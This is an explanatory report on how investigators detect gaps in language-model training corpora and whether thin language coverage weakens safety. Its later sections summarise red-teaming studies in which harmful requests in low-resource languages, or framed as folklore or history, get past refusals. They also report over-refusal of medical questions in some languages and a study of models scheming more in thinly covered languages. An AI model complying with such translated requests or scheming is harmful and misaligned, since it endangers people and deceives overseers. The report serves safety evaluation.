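For small models, researchers can check influence estimates by removing text and retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together at least ten times. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names. If a name was not very common, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it alone. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

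The first model had learned 20.5% of the facts, or about 660, and the second model still answered about 60% of these correctly, failing on 261. The software may have missed some mentions, and the models chose from a list of candidates, so the second model could sometimes have picked a common answer or inferred the right one from related facts. It also got some facts right that the first model had got wrong. With Warsaw gone from the text, for instance, Prague could become the top choice for the capital of the Czech Republic. When a model chooses from a list, a correct answer is therefore weaker evidence that the corpus stated the fact.

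Sindlinger and colleagues then tested three influence methods on the facts that did depend on the removed sentences. With the best method, only 26% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both names. With another, 66% mentioned just one of them, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods did better on grammar, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the relevant construction. The estimates for facts could still be right, because sentences with only one of the names may have helped the model learn the fact. The researchers trained each model only once and searched only a sample of the corpus.

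Other methods follow the training run step by step instead of relying on the final weights. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods' estimates with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step. Existing methods assume a simpler update rule than AdamW, which most developers use. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at the lowest of three learning rates (the size of each update). For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at the highest of the three rates tested on it, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. Errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps that followed the example. Pretraining runs are far longer than these experiments, so estimates for documents used early in pretraining are probably much less accurate.

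A coverage gap usually involves many documents, and the combined effect of removing them is harder to predict. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) retrained a 50-million-parameter model on different subsets of a 10-billion-token pool and measured how well attribution methods predicted which subsets would give the best results. Adding up the scores of individual documents gave an average rank correlation of 0.118 when the scores came from TRAK and 0.174 when they came from TracIn, both established methods. Their own method, GRASP, reached 0.361, which still leaves most of the ranking unexplained. GRASP lowers the predicted value of documents that push the weights in the same direction, because removing one of two near-copies changes little.

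Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, stress that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mix of data are different interventions, and that an estimate of one's effect doesn't hold for the others. They cite an experiment in which removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Predicting what a model would have learned from a missing source requires estimating the effect of a fourth intervention, adding many documents at once.

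### Outputs with no similar passage

Researchers can also reverse the question and look for outputs that resemble nothing in the corpus. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, did this for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public corpora. They originally called the property un-attributability and now call it semantic novelty. An exact search would count every paraphrase as new, so they compare meanings, in four steps:

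1. Embed: software splits the corpus into chunks of 512 tokens and turns each into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. Retrieve: for each output, a search finds the 100 chunks with the closest vectors.
3. Rerank: a slower, more precise model compares pieces of the output, from 50 to 500 tokens long, with those chunks and keeps the highest similarity for each piece.
4. Score: the researchers divide this similarity by the median for human-written text from outside the corpus.

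A score of 1 means the output is about as close to the corpus as new human writing is, and a lower score means it is more novel. The division matters because some subjects and text lengths produce high similarities no matter who wrote the text.

SmolLM's continuations of human-written passages scored about 1. Text the models wrote without a prompt was closer to the corpus, which supports using such samples to study what a corpus contained. Chat-trained versions produced more novel answers than the original models, even among correct answers. A low score for a chat model may therefore reflect its later training rather than a gap in the pretraining corpus.

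One pair of answers shows how hard the scores are to interpret. On the question of what happens if you swallow gum, the original SmolLM2's answer, that it is not harmful, scored 4.88. The chat version's answer, that gum can block the digestive system, scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both as correct, although the reference answer is that gum passes through. They caution that nonsense would also score as novel, and that the scores describe a model's outputs in general and are not suited to tracing where a single output came from.

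The opposite mistake is also possible, because a false statement can be very similar to a true one. If a model gives the wrong birthday for someone, a passage with the right birthday will closely match the output except for the date. The high similarity score would then hide the error, and the matching passage would show that the corpus contained the correct date.

Another weakness of exact matching is that much ordinary text has no match. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) looked for passages that a model had copied from its training corpus. They gave the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model short quotations from Wikipedia articles on four scientific subjects and let it continue. From its output, they took every run of six tokens in which the model had given each token a probability of at least 0.9. Although the model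 was confident in these runs, only 41% of the 4,701 appeared anywhere in the Pile, its training corpus. The share was 67% for drugs and 25% for nuclear physics.

Wuhrmann and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains less text on nuclear physics. The low share of matches only weakly supports this, because some subjects also use more repetitive wording than others. Long drug names, for example, recur in the same form. The unmatched runs included ordinary phrases such as "Developmental genetics is also the". Some may be false negatives, because the search index split text into tokens differently from Pythia. In other cases the model was partly repeating its prompt, which makes the next token easy to predict whatever the corpus contained.

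Questions written by people also contain many unmatched strings. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) checked NQ-Open, a set of plain factual questions, against the 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of RedPajama. About 21% of the four-token sequences in the questions and 44% of the five-token sequences never occur there. One of the missing strings is "asked king to send him". RedPajama has plenty of text about kings, so a corpus can cover a subject even when a particular string about it is missing.

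An output that nothing in the corpus supports may still be a sound generalization. The sum 48,213 + 7,969 = 56,182 probably appears in no corpus, but a model that has learned addition can get it right. Models can also combine passages. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the model answered that a man's native language was Dutch, although the most influential passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks with invented language rules as evidence that models can apply abstract rules. The tasks' phrases and answers seem to be absent from the eight corpora searched. The paper only infers from this that the rules themselves are absent, and it acknowledges that a more exhaustive search is possible.

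To distinguish generalization from confabulation, an investigator has to check whether the output is true and whether anyone could have worked it out. If a model gives a false birthday and the corpus contains no passage with the right one, a gap in the corpus is a good explanation. A correct sum that is missing from the corpus doesn't indicate a gap worth reporting. True statements are harder to classify when they could be either lucky guesses or inferences, like the one about the death in Addis Ababa.

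### Testing whether the corpus contained a particular text

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data by examining the probabilities the model assigns to it. Unlike the earlier methods in this section, it doesn't require the corpus, so an outsider needs only the text and the model's token probabilities.

The simplest test is the average loss, since a model should find text it has trained on easier to predict. But it would also find a nursery rhyme easy in any case. Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks only at the most surprising tokens:

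Min-K% score = average of log p(xₜ) over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability

Here p(xₜ) is the probability of the actual token at position t, and k is usually 20. The idea is that even an easy text contains a few names or odd word choices that a model is unlikely to predict unless it was trained on them. A higher score suggests that the text was in the corpus.

Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, compare each token with the one the model considered most likely:

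gₜ = (log p(xₜ) − log p of the most likely token) / σₜ

σₜ is the standard deviation of the log probabilities at that position. Suppose the actual token had a probability of 0.02. If the model's favourite had only 0.04, the difference in logs is −0.7, and the model was merely unsure. If the favourite had 0.9, the difference is −3.8, and the model was confidently wrong. Min-K% treats these two cases alike. Gap-K% counts the second more heavily against membership, because training strongly penalises confident errors on text in the corpus. It then averages the scores of neighbouring tokens and takes the mean of the lowest 20%.

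Accuracy depends greatly on the benchmark. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a text from the corpus scores higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows results for Gap-K% on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Benchmark and type of text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| WikiMIA: Wikipedia, split by date | 74–75% |
| MIMIR: Wikipedia | 58.6% |
| MIMIR: computer code | 74.1% |
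| MIMIR: biomedical papers | 54.3% |
| MIMIR: general web pages | 52.0% |
| MIMIR: mathematics problems | 50.1% |
| MIMIR: average of all seven types | 57.3% |

WikiMIA uses timestamps to label Wikipedia pages about events as inside or outside the training data, so the two groups also differ in subject. A method could score well by detecting that a page concerns recent people and events, even if it couldn't determine whether the model had trained on any particular page. Such a test is closer to measuring a knowledge cutoff. MIMIR draws both groups from the Pile's own sources and is designed to keep them as similar as possible. The same method, applied to the same model, scores much lower on the Wikipedia part of MIMIR than on WikiMIA. This suggests that the date split accounts for much of the higher score, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

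Progress on MIMIR has been slow. Average loss alone scores 54.5%, Min-K% scores 55.5% and Gap-K% scores 57.3%. Kwak and Kim explain that a model sees each pretraining text only a few times among a huge number of others, which leaves little trace. Larger models show somewhat more of a trace, with Gap-K% scoring 52.1% on the smallest Pythia tested and 57.3% on the largest. This trend may continue in today's much larger models, but those models also train on far more text.

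A negative result is therefore weak evidence of absence. Suppose the scores inside and outside the corpus follow two normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 57.3% then means that their averages are only about 0.26 standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the test gives a negative result for 55% of absent texts and 45% of present ones. If the prior chance of absence is 0.2, as in the earlier invented example:

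P(absent | negative) = (0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45) ≈ 0.23

In that example, one wrong answer to a plain question raised the chance of absence from 0.2 to 0.44. That was the absence of a fact, whereas a membership test concerns a text, but the comparison shows how little a negative test result adds. A stricter threshold doesn't help. If the test is set to wrongly flag only 5% of absent texts as present, it detects only about 8% of present ones, and a negative result leaves the chance of absence at almost exactly 0.2.

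Even a perfect test would cover only the text being tested, but the same fact could appear in thousands of other documents, as copies of Wikipedia articles remained in Falcon's corpus.

Testing a whole collection of documents could give a clearer result. If an investigator averaged the scores of 100 independent documents from one website, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations would be 2.6 times the standard error of the average, which is large enough to notice. But the investigator would also need similar documents that were certainly not in the corpus, to estimate what the average would be if the site were absent. Newer pages from the same site would have the same problem as WikiMIA, because they would differ in date as well as membership.

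## What do models whose gaps were made on purpose show?

When researchers leave a period or a subject out of a corpus, the resulting model predicts text about it less well and seldom answers questions about it correctly. At a date boundary, the change in performance is usually spread over decades. A few stray documents barely affect the averages, but the model can learn facts from them that the researchers meant to exclude.

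A model with a known gap is the best test of any method for finding gaps, because investigators can check whether the method's result is correct. They can also check results by searching an open corpus, but the facts missing from an ordinary corpus are mostly obscure, and a model might get those wrong even if they were present. With deliberate removal, researchers can take out a subject as large as the Second World War or a whole branch of biology. They can also train a second model on the same corpus with that text left in, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the gap.

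### Keeping later text out

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from scanned books in Harvard's library. The researchers selected books by the dates in library records, then used rules to delete library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. In later training, each example answer came from a document written before 1913 and could use only words from that document, plus a short list of function words such as "the".

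Some later text still got into the training corpus. The library's date for a single book is the year of printing, but its date for a journal may be the year the series began, so a volume from 1920 can be dated 1882. TypewriterLM generated a statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in November 1918. The researchers found a likely source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882. An earlier version of the model generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced that description to the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

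Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, had similar trouble with a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Thirteen scans came from lending collections of modern editions, and the date field identified none of them. Searching the text for later years wrongly flags old documents that mention the future, such as one from 1908 that describes a loan running until 1968. Kocur estimated that, after cleaning, later text from one of the two sources still made up 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus.

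*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The developers used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases, but Talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. It also has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany.

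### Answers on each side of the boundary

Luo and colleagues built a test from 2,344 events in Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. Each question describes an event and asks the model to explain it and give the year. A correct answer counts as knowledge if the event came before the model's cutoff and as a leak if it came after. They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year and events whose questions Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could not answer correctly, which left 1,744.

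Gemini also graded the answers. The strict grade requires the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed grade requires only the detail.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, pretrained only | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, after later training | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
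| Talkie, pretrained only | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, after later training | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low rates after the cutoff are weak evidence on their own that the corpus contains no later text. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model of London English from 1800 to 1875, gave no correct answers under the strict grade on either side of its cutoff, so it would pass a test for leaks however much later text its corpus contained.

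These results allow the kind of calculation in the first section to be done with real values instead of invented ones. Under the relaxed grade, the finished Talkie failed on 99.1% of events after its cutoff and 46.7% of earlier ones, so a failure is only about 2.1 times as likely when an event is absent from the corpus as when it is present. If the prior chance of absence is 0.2, one failure raises that chance to 0.35 for Talkie and only to 0.24 for TypewriterLM. A correct answer is far more informative, because Talkie answered correctly about 59 times as often for events before the cutoff as for later ones. One correct answer therefore lowers the chance of absence from 0.2 to about 0.004. These figures count every event before the cutoff as present in the corpus, although some may not be.

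Talkie's strict score rose from 2.9% to 34.5% after further training. Some of the gain may come from new facts, since that training used old encyclopedias and conversations with Claude. But most of it probably comes from learning to answer questions, which would mean many of the pretrained model's failures were not caused by gaps in its corpus.

### How sharp the boundary is

Luo and colleagues also measured each model's surprisal on the description and year of an event, in bits per byte. This is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the text, divided by the text's length in bytes. The average rose from 1.24 before the cutoff to 1.60 after it for the pretrained TypewriterLM, and from 1.14 to 1.61 for the pretrained Talkie. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on modern text, showed no such rise for events in the early 20th century. Its average rose from 0.86 to 1.21 after its own cutoff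 in 2023, but the test has only 38 events that recent.

Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at almost 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. This surprise increased gradually after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Text from before 1931 probably mentions many of the people and institutions involved in events of the early 1930s, which makes those events easier to predict.

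The loss of Kocur's largest model, which has 349 million parameters, was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words of the period, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap. This comparison tests whether a model has seen the vocabulary of a period, not whether it has learned particular facts.

The most carefully controlled evidence about a date boundary comes from *Lüshi-1840*. Its main model has 983 million parameters and was trained on 12,262 Classical Chinese books, or 1.28 billion characters. The test text is a set of official annals, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that cover 1645 to 1911. Some passages are hard for any model to predict, so the researcher divided the model's prediction error on each passage by that of a modern model. This ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Four other modern models showed almost no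 change.

The ratio rose gradually, from 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 for the last years covered. Someone who didn't know the intended cutoff could not have inferred it from this curve.

Comparing two nearly identical models gave a clearer result. The researcher trained two models with 294 million parameters, one on text up to 1840 and the other on the same text plus 34.3 million characters of later court records and books, which added 2.7%. The two models' surprise differed by at most 2% on text from every decade up to the 1810s. On text from the 1820s, where the added records begin, surprise was 7% higher for the model trained without them, and from the 1840s on it was 10 to 20% higher.

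A processing error provided another test by leaving the court records for 1821 to 1861 out of an earlier version of the larger corpus. Compared with the model trained on the full records, the model trained on this version had 5 to 10% higher surprisal for events of the 1820s to 1850s, and its surprisal was within 3% for every other decade. The method can therefore locate a missing source to within a few decades, but only if the investigator has a similar model that was trained on that source.

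Without such a model, the effect of a text's style can be mistaken for a gap in the training corpus. The later events were also 9 to 20% harder for five other models of older Chinese text, none of which had a cutoff at 1840. One of them was trained on the annals used in the test.

As Chen and colleagues found for Classical Chinese, a pretrained model's surprise at a subject also doesn't lead it to express more doubt.

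### How small a leak matters

The first corpus for Lüshi-1840 shows how badly a date filter can fail. Most of the books had no date, so the researcher used software to assign each one to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The software wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained little text from after 1644, but thousands of mentions of reigns that began after 1850.

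Only one of the tests exposed this later text. In that test, the researcher gave the model a list of reign names ending with the one current in 1840. The model's top choice for the next character was the first character of the following reign name, which dates from 1851. After the researcher rebuilt the corpus, that character ranked 203rd.

The rebuilt corpus still contains later text. A search for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used found at least four books probably written after 1840, about 0.05% of the corpus, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor. *Lüshi-1840* reports that none of its tests on the model would detect this material. By contrast, adding 2.7% of later text to the smaller model's training data removed about half of the rise in surprise after 1840. The effect was this large because the added text included sources for the annals used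 in the test.

How much a leak matters therefore depends on what it contains and what the investigator asks. One volume of a mineral yearbook will hardly change a model's average surprisal on descriptions of 20th-century events, but it may be enough for the model to learn when Czechoslovakia was founded.

### Removing a subject

In the largest experiment of this kind, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) removed text about hazardous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some from the full text and some from filtered text. The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This took out 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. For the filtered models, the researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that all the models trained on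 the same amount.

The researchers measured knowledge of the subject with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related facts that are not themselves dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they gave the model one answer at a time and compared the probabilities it assigned to each.

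On the second version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but did not fall as far. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for picking an option, which a tester could mistake for remaining knowledge. Filtering had little or no effect on scores on tests of other subjects, common sense, and reading comprehension.

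The experiment also helps distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a subject it has already learned.

| Test | Filtered text | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions on the subject | Low scores | Low scores |
| After more training on unrelated Wikipedia text | Still low | Scores recover quickly |
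| With a passage containing the answer in the prompt | High scores | Low scores |

An outsider can run the third test on any model. If a model answers well with the passage but not without it, it can understand the subject and doesn't refuse to discuss it. But the result doesn't show that the corpus lacked the fact, because the passage would also help a model that had stored the fact but couldn't recall it.

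### Teaching the missing subject

If a model's knowledge of a subject were only suppressed, a little training on that subject should restore it. O'Brien and colleagues took models whose training data had been filtered to remove a subject, then trained them on up to 305 million tokens of scientific papers about it, over about 10,000 steps. These models resisted relearning the subject for more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Such slow relearning suggests that the information was missing but does not prove it.

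Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenge this interpretation. A model decides which earlier tokens to draw on by multiplying two vectors, a query q and a key k. Scaling one up and the other down by the same factor, α, leaves the product unchanged:

(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

The rescaled model gives exactly the same answers, but a step of ordinary gradient descent effectively changes its query weights 1/α² as much as before and its key weights α² times as much. With α = 8, these factors are 1/64 and 64. Rosati and colleagues applied this rescaling to the *Deep Ignorance* models and trained them for 293 steps on questions about the removed subject.

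| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rescaled filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on the training questions, and the slowed unfiltered model did slightly worse on new questions than the original filtered model. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which varied by several points, and the training was much shorter than in the original experiment. Still, the results show that slow relearning does not prove that text is missing. They do not cast doubt on the filtered models' low scores before retraining, because rescaling does not change a model's answers.

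How quickly a model relearns also depends on what researchers measure. *DETER* (2026) reports that a model with about a billion parameters, trained without medical text, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Much of that improvement may come from learning the papers' vocabulary and style, which takes far less text than learning the facts needed to answer questions.

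### Small and old-text models as stand-ins

These models are more useful for learning which signs a gap produces than for predicting how large those signs will be in a current model. Old-text models differ from modern ones in much more than their cutoff. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) use Talkie to study people's views of the past and note that no available model differs from Talkie only in its cutoff.

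Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, using Talkie's design and the same amount of computing. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. They suspect the rest comes from the mix of subjects and from errors in the scanned text. In a separate experiment, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A historical model can therefore fail on a fact because the page that states it was badly transcribed.

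Talkie also has trouble expressing what it has learned. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about the English-speaking world from 1831 to 1930. When open models were scored on the probabilities they gave to possible answers, the pretrained Talkie did best, with 44.0% on questions of knowledge and inference, against 34.1% for its modern counterpart. But when models had to write their own answers, the chat version of Talkie scored 22.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%. Inferring the gaps in Talkie's corpus from its written answers would greatly exaggerate them.

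If a current model fails on a well-known fact, that should be stronger evidence that the fact is missing from its corpus. A model that failed on 15% of the well-known facts in its corpus and nearly all of those missing from it would be almost seven times as likely to fail on a missing fact as on one in the corpus, compared with about twice as likely for Talkie.

Model size also changes the effect of removing a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text from the corpora of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either whole documents or only the medical words and passages within them. With both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. When only words and passages were removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with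 about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, leaving the largest model level with an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

Larger models may also learn more from whatever a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites research in which it took about the same number of planted documents to change the behaviour of larger and smaller models, and infers that larger models need more accurate filters. A review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), treats the question as open. It also finds that filtering has had lasting effects for whole scientific fields but not for narrower topics. The clear results for hazardous biology may therefore not extend to a gap that covers only one disease or one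 town.

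## Are models less safe in languages that their corpus covers thinly?

Many models comply with harmful requests more often in low-resource languages than in English, but some comply most often in English. Nearly all studies of this question lack data on how much text in each language a model's corpus contained, so they can show that a model is less safe in low-resource languages, but not that missing text is the reason.

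Studies from 2023 and 2024, such as *All Languages Matter* (2023), found that models of the time gave more unsafe answers outside English, especially in languages with little text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, covers the later research. They selected 50 of about 1,500 papers and concluded that safety training developed mainly in English still carries over poorly. Relying partly on work from 2024, they name uneven pretraining coverage as one of the main causes. The review doesn't combine the studies' results numerically, so it doesn't estimate the size of the difference.

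### Refusals in West African languages

Lemofouet and colleagues found few safety tests for African languages. One is *LSR: Linguistic Safety Robustness Benchmark for Low-Resource West African Languages* (Faruna, 2026). In January 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the benchmark's harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Faruna points out that this order roughly matches how much text each language has online. Yoruba has the most of the four African languages, while Igala has about 2 million speakers and almost no presence in language datasets.

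The order is weak evidence because LSR has only 14 requests per language. The difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three requests. If Gemini refused 5 of the 14 Igala requests, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate is about 16% to 61%. If it refused 8 of the 14 Yoruba requests, the interval is about 33% to 79%.

The drop from English is too large to be chance, but language may not be the only cause. The English prompts were direct requests for harmful information, while many of the prompts in other languages were framed as history, folklore or drama. Faruna reports that such framing also made the model more compliant in English and argues that language mattered more, but gives no separate refusal rates for framed requests in English. The refusal-detection software searched for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it would count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance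 unless the reply was shorter than 20 words.

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They gave six older models, including GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3, the same 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language judged separately whether each reply was harmful, whether it was helpful, and whether it showed that the model understood the request.

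The models refused up to 69% of requests in English but as few as 0% in Yoruba, largely because they did not understand the Yoruba requests. Some models also gave fewer harmful answers because they did not understand what was asked. Most models still gave harmful answers more often in the Nigerian languages than in English, and GPT-4o Mini's rate was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba. Aya 101, trained to cover 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests, so a developer's list of supported languages is weak evidence of how well a model handles each one.

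The three kinds of reply need to be counted separately. For example, suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in each of two languages.

| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 70 | 20 |
| Harmful | 25 | 30 |
| Irrelevant or incoherent | 5 | 50 |
| **Harmful, as a share of all replies** | **25%** | **30%** |
| **Harmful, as a share of replies that made sense** | **26%** | **60%** |

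The refusal rate falls by 50 points, but the model gives only five more harmful answers. The share of all replies that are harmful reflects the harm the model does today. Among replies that made sense, that share is a better guide to whether safety training carried over, and to what might happen once a newer model understands the language.

Measured refusal rates also depend on the refusal detector. In *AfriGuard* (2026), models refused unsafe requests less often in ten African languages than in English translation. A detector built for the study found more refusals in the African languages than a standard one did, possibly because it could process longer replies without cutting them off.

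### Whether the difference follows the amount of text

If thin coverage made models less safe, the languages with the least text should usually have the worst results. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 in the other five languages: eight each in Swahili and Bengali, five in Tagalog, and 14 in Hindi and Yoruba combined. No language had more than eight, so the Hindi and Yoruba counts differed by at most two, although Hindi has far more text online. These results suggest a difference between English and the other languages, but no steady decline in safety as the amount of text falls. The counts are small, and the test relied on machine translation and an automatic judge.

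A much larger test, in Migone's *Global Security Blind Spots* (2026), covers 78 low-resource languages. Migone translated requests that ten models had handled safely in English. Depending on the model, an average of 21.9% to 44.4% of the translated requests got an unsafe reply. Migone warns that the ranking of the languages partly reflects broken translations. The test also can't show whether a model is less safe in English, because it uses only requests that got safe replies in English. Some of those requests might get an unsafe reply if they were repeated in English.

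Some models are least safe in English, the opposite of what thin coverage would predict. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages to commercial models from five developers. They tested 61 configurations, most of which were the same models with different randomness settings, and collected ten replies to each request. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as thin coverage would predict. But 22 configurations gave unsafe replies most often in English, including all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Averaged over its configurations, Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

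Grok's lower rate in Bengali does not seem to come from failing to understand the language. Zhang and colleagues had another model check the replies for incomprehension, and it found it in only 2.2% of cases. After they corrected for these cases, Grok's rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in the low-resource languages. However, the requests were translated from English and may work best in the original. A second dataset also showed the reversal, but it too relied on translation.

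To separate the possible reasons for an unsafe reply, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together:

P(safe reply) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is a model's general tendency to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for the model's performance in a particular language. The term β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language, and τ is any further difficulty of that request in that language. The number α measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. If θ + δ equals β + γ + τ, the model has a 50% chance of responding safely.

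The estimates of τ suggest that part of the problem lies with particular requests. After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. The most affected requests more often concerned physical crimes such as theft. A few had been mistranslated, such as "hot-wire a car", which became "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ.

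Differences between models can also be much larger than any plausible effect of coverage. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports the average success rate of harmful requests in low-resource languages for seven open models. The rate was 1.2% for gpt-oss-20b and 37.2% for Mistral-Nemo. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it was 3.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 16.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The two probably learned from a similar mix of languages, so something other than coverage must explain most of the difference.

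### What tests of newer models report

Tests by governments and developers suggest that safety differs little between English and other languages with plenty of text. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes in which safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and strongest against violations of copyright and other intellectual property. When human reviewers and an automatic judge disagreed, the exercise used the human rating.

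Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model avoided helping with 94.67% of them without a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), and with 99.53% on Anthropic's own website. Each figure combines all seven languages, so a weakness in one could go unnoticed. If each language had the same number of requests, rates of 95.5% in six languages and 89.7% in the seventh would average to about 94.67%, even though the seventh would have more than twice as many harmful replies as each of the others.

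*Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports an overall rate of 97.84% and minimal differences across the same seven languages. Yoruba and Igala are probably covered more thinly than any of the seven, so these results don't show whether the difference persists in the languages where it would be most likely.

Models can also be too cautious in smaller languages. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 2% of medical questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages. A higher refusal rate in a language therefore does not always mean the model is safer in it, so a study needs to include harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

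### Scheming in six languages

Besides refusing harmful requests, a safe model should not scheme, which means secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) report scheming scores 34.2% higher in four languages that they believe have less training text than English and Chinese. The result is suggestive at best, because about half of the difference comes from one behaviour, which they seem to have measured in very few scenarios.

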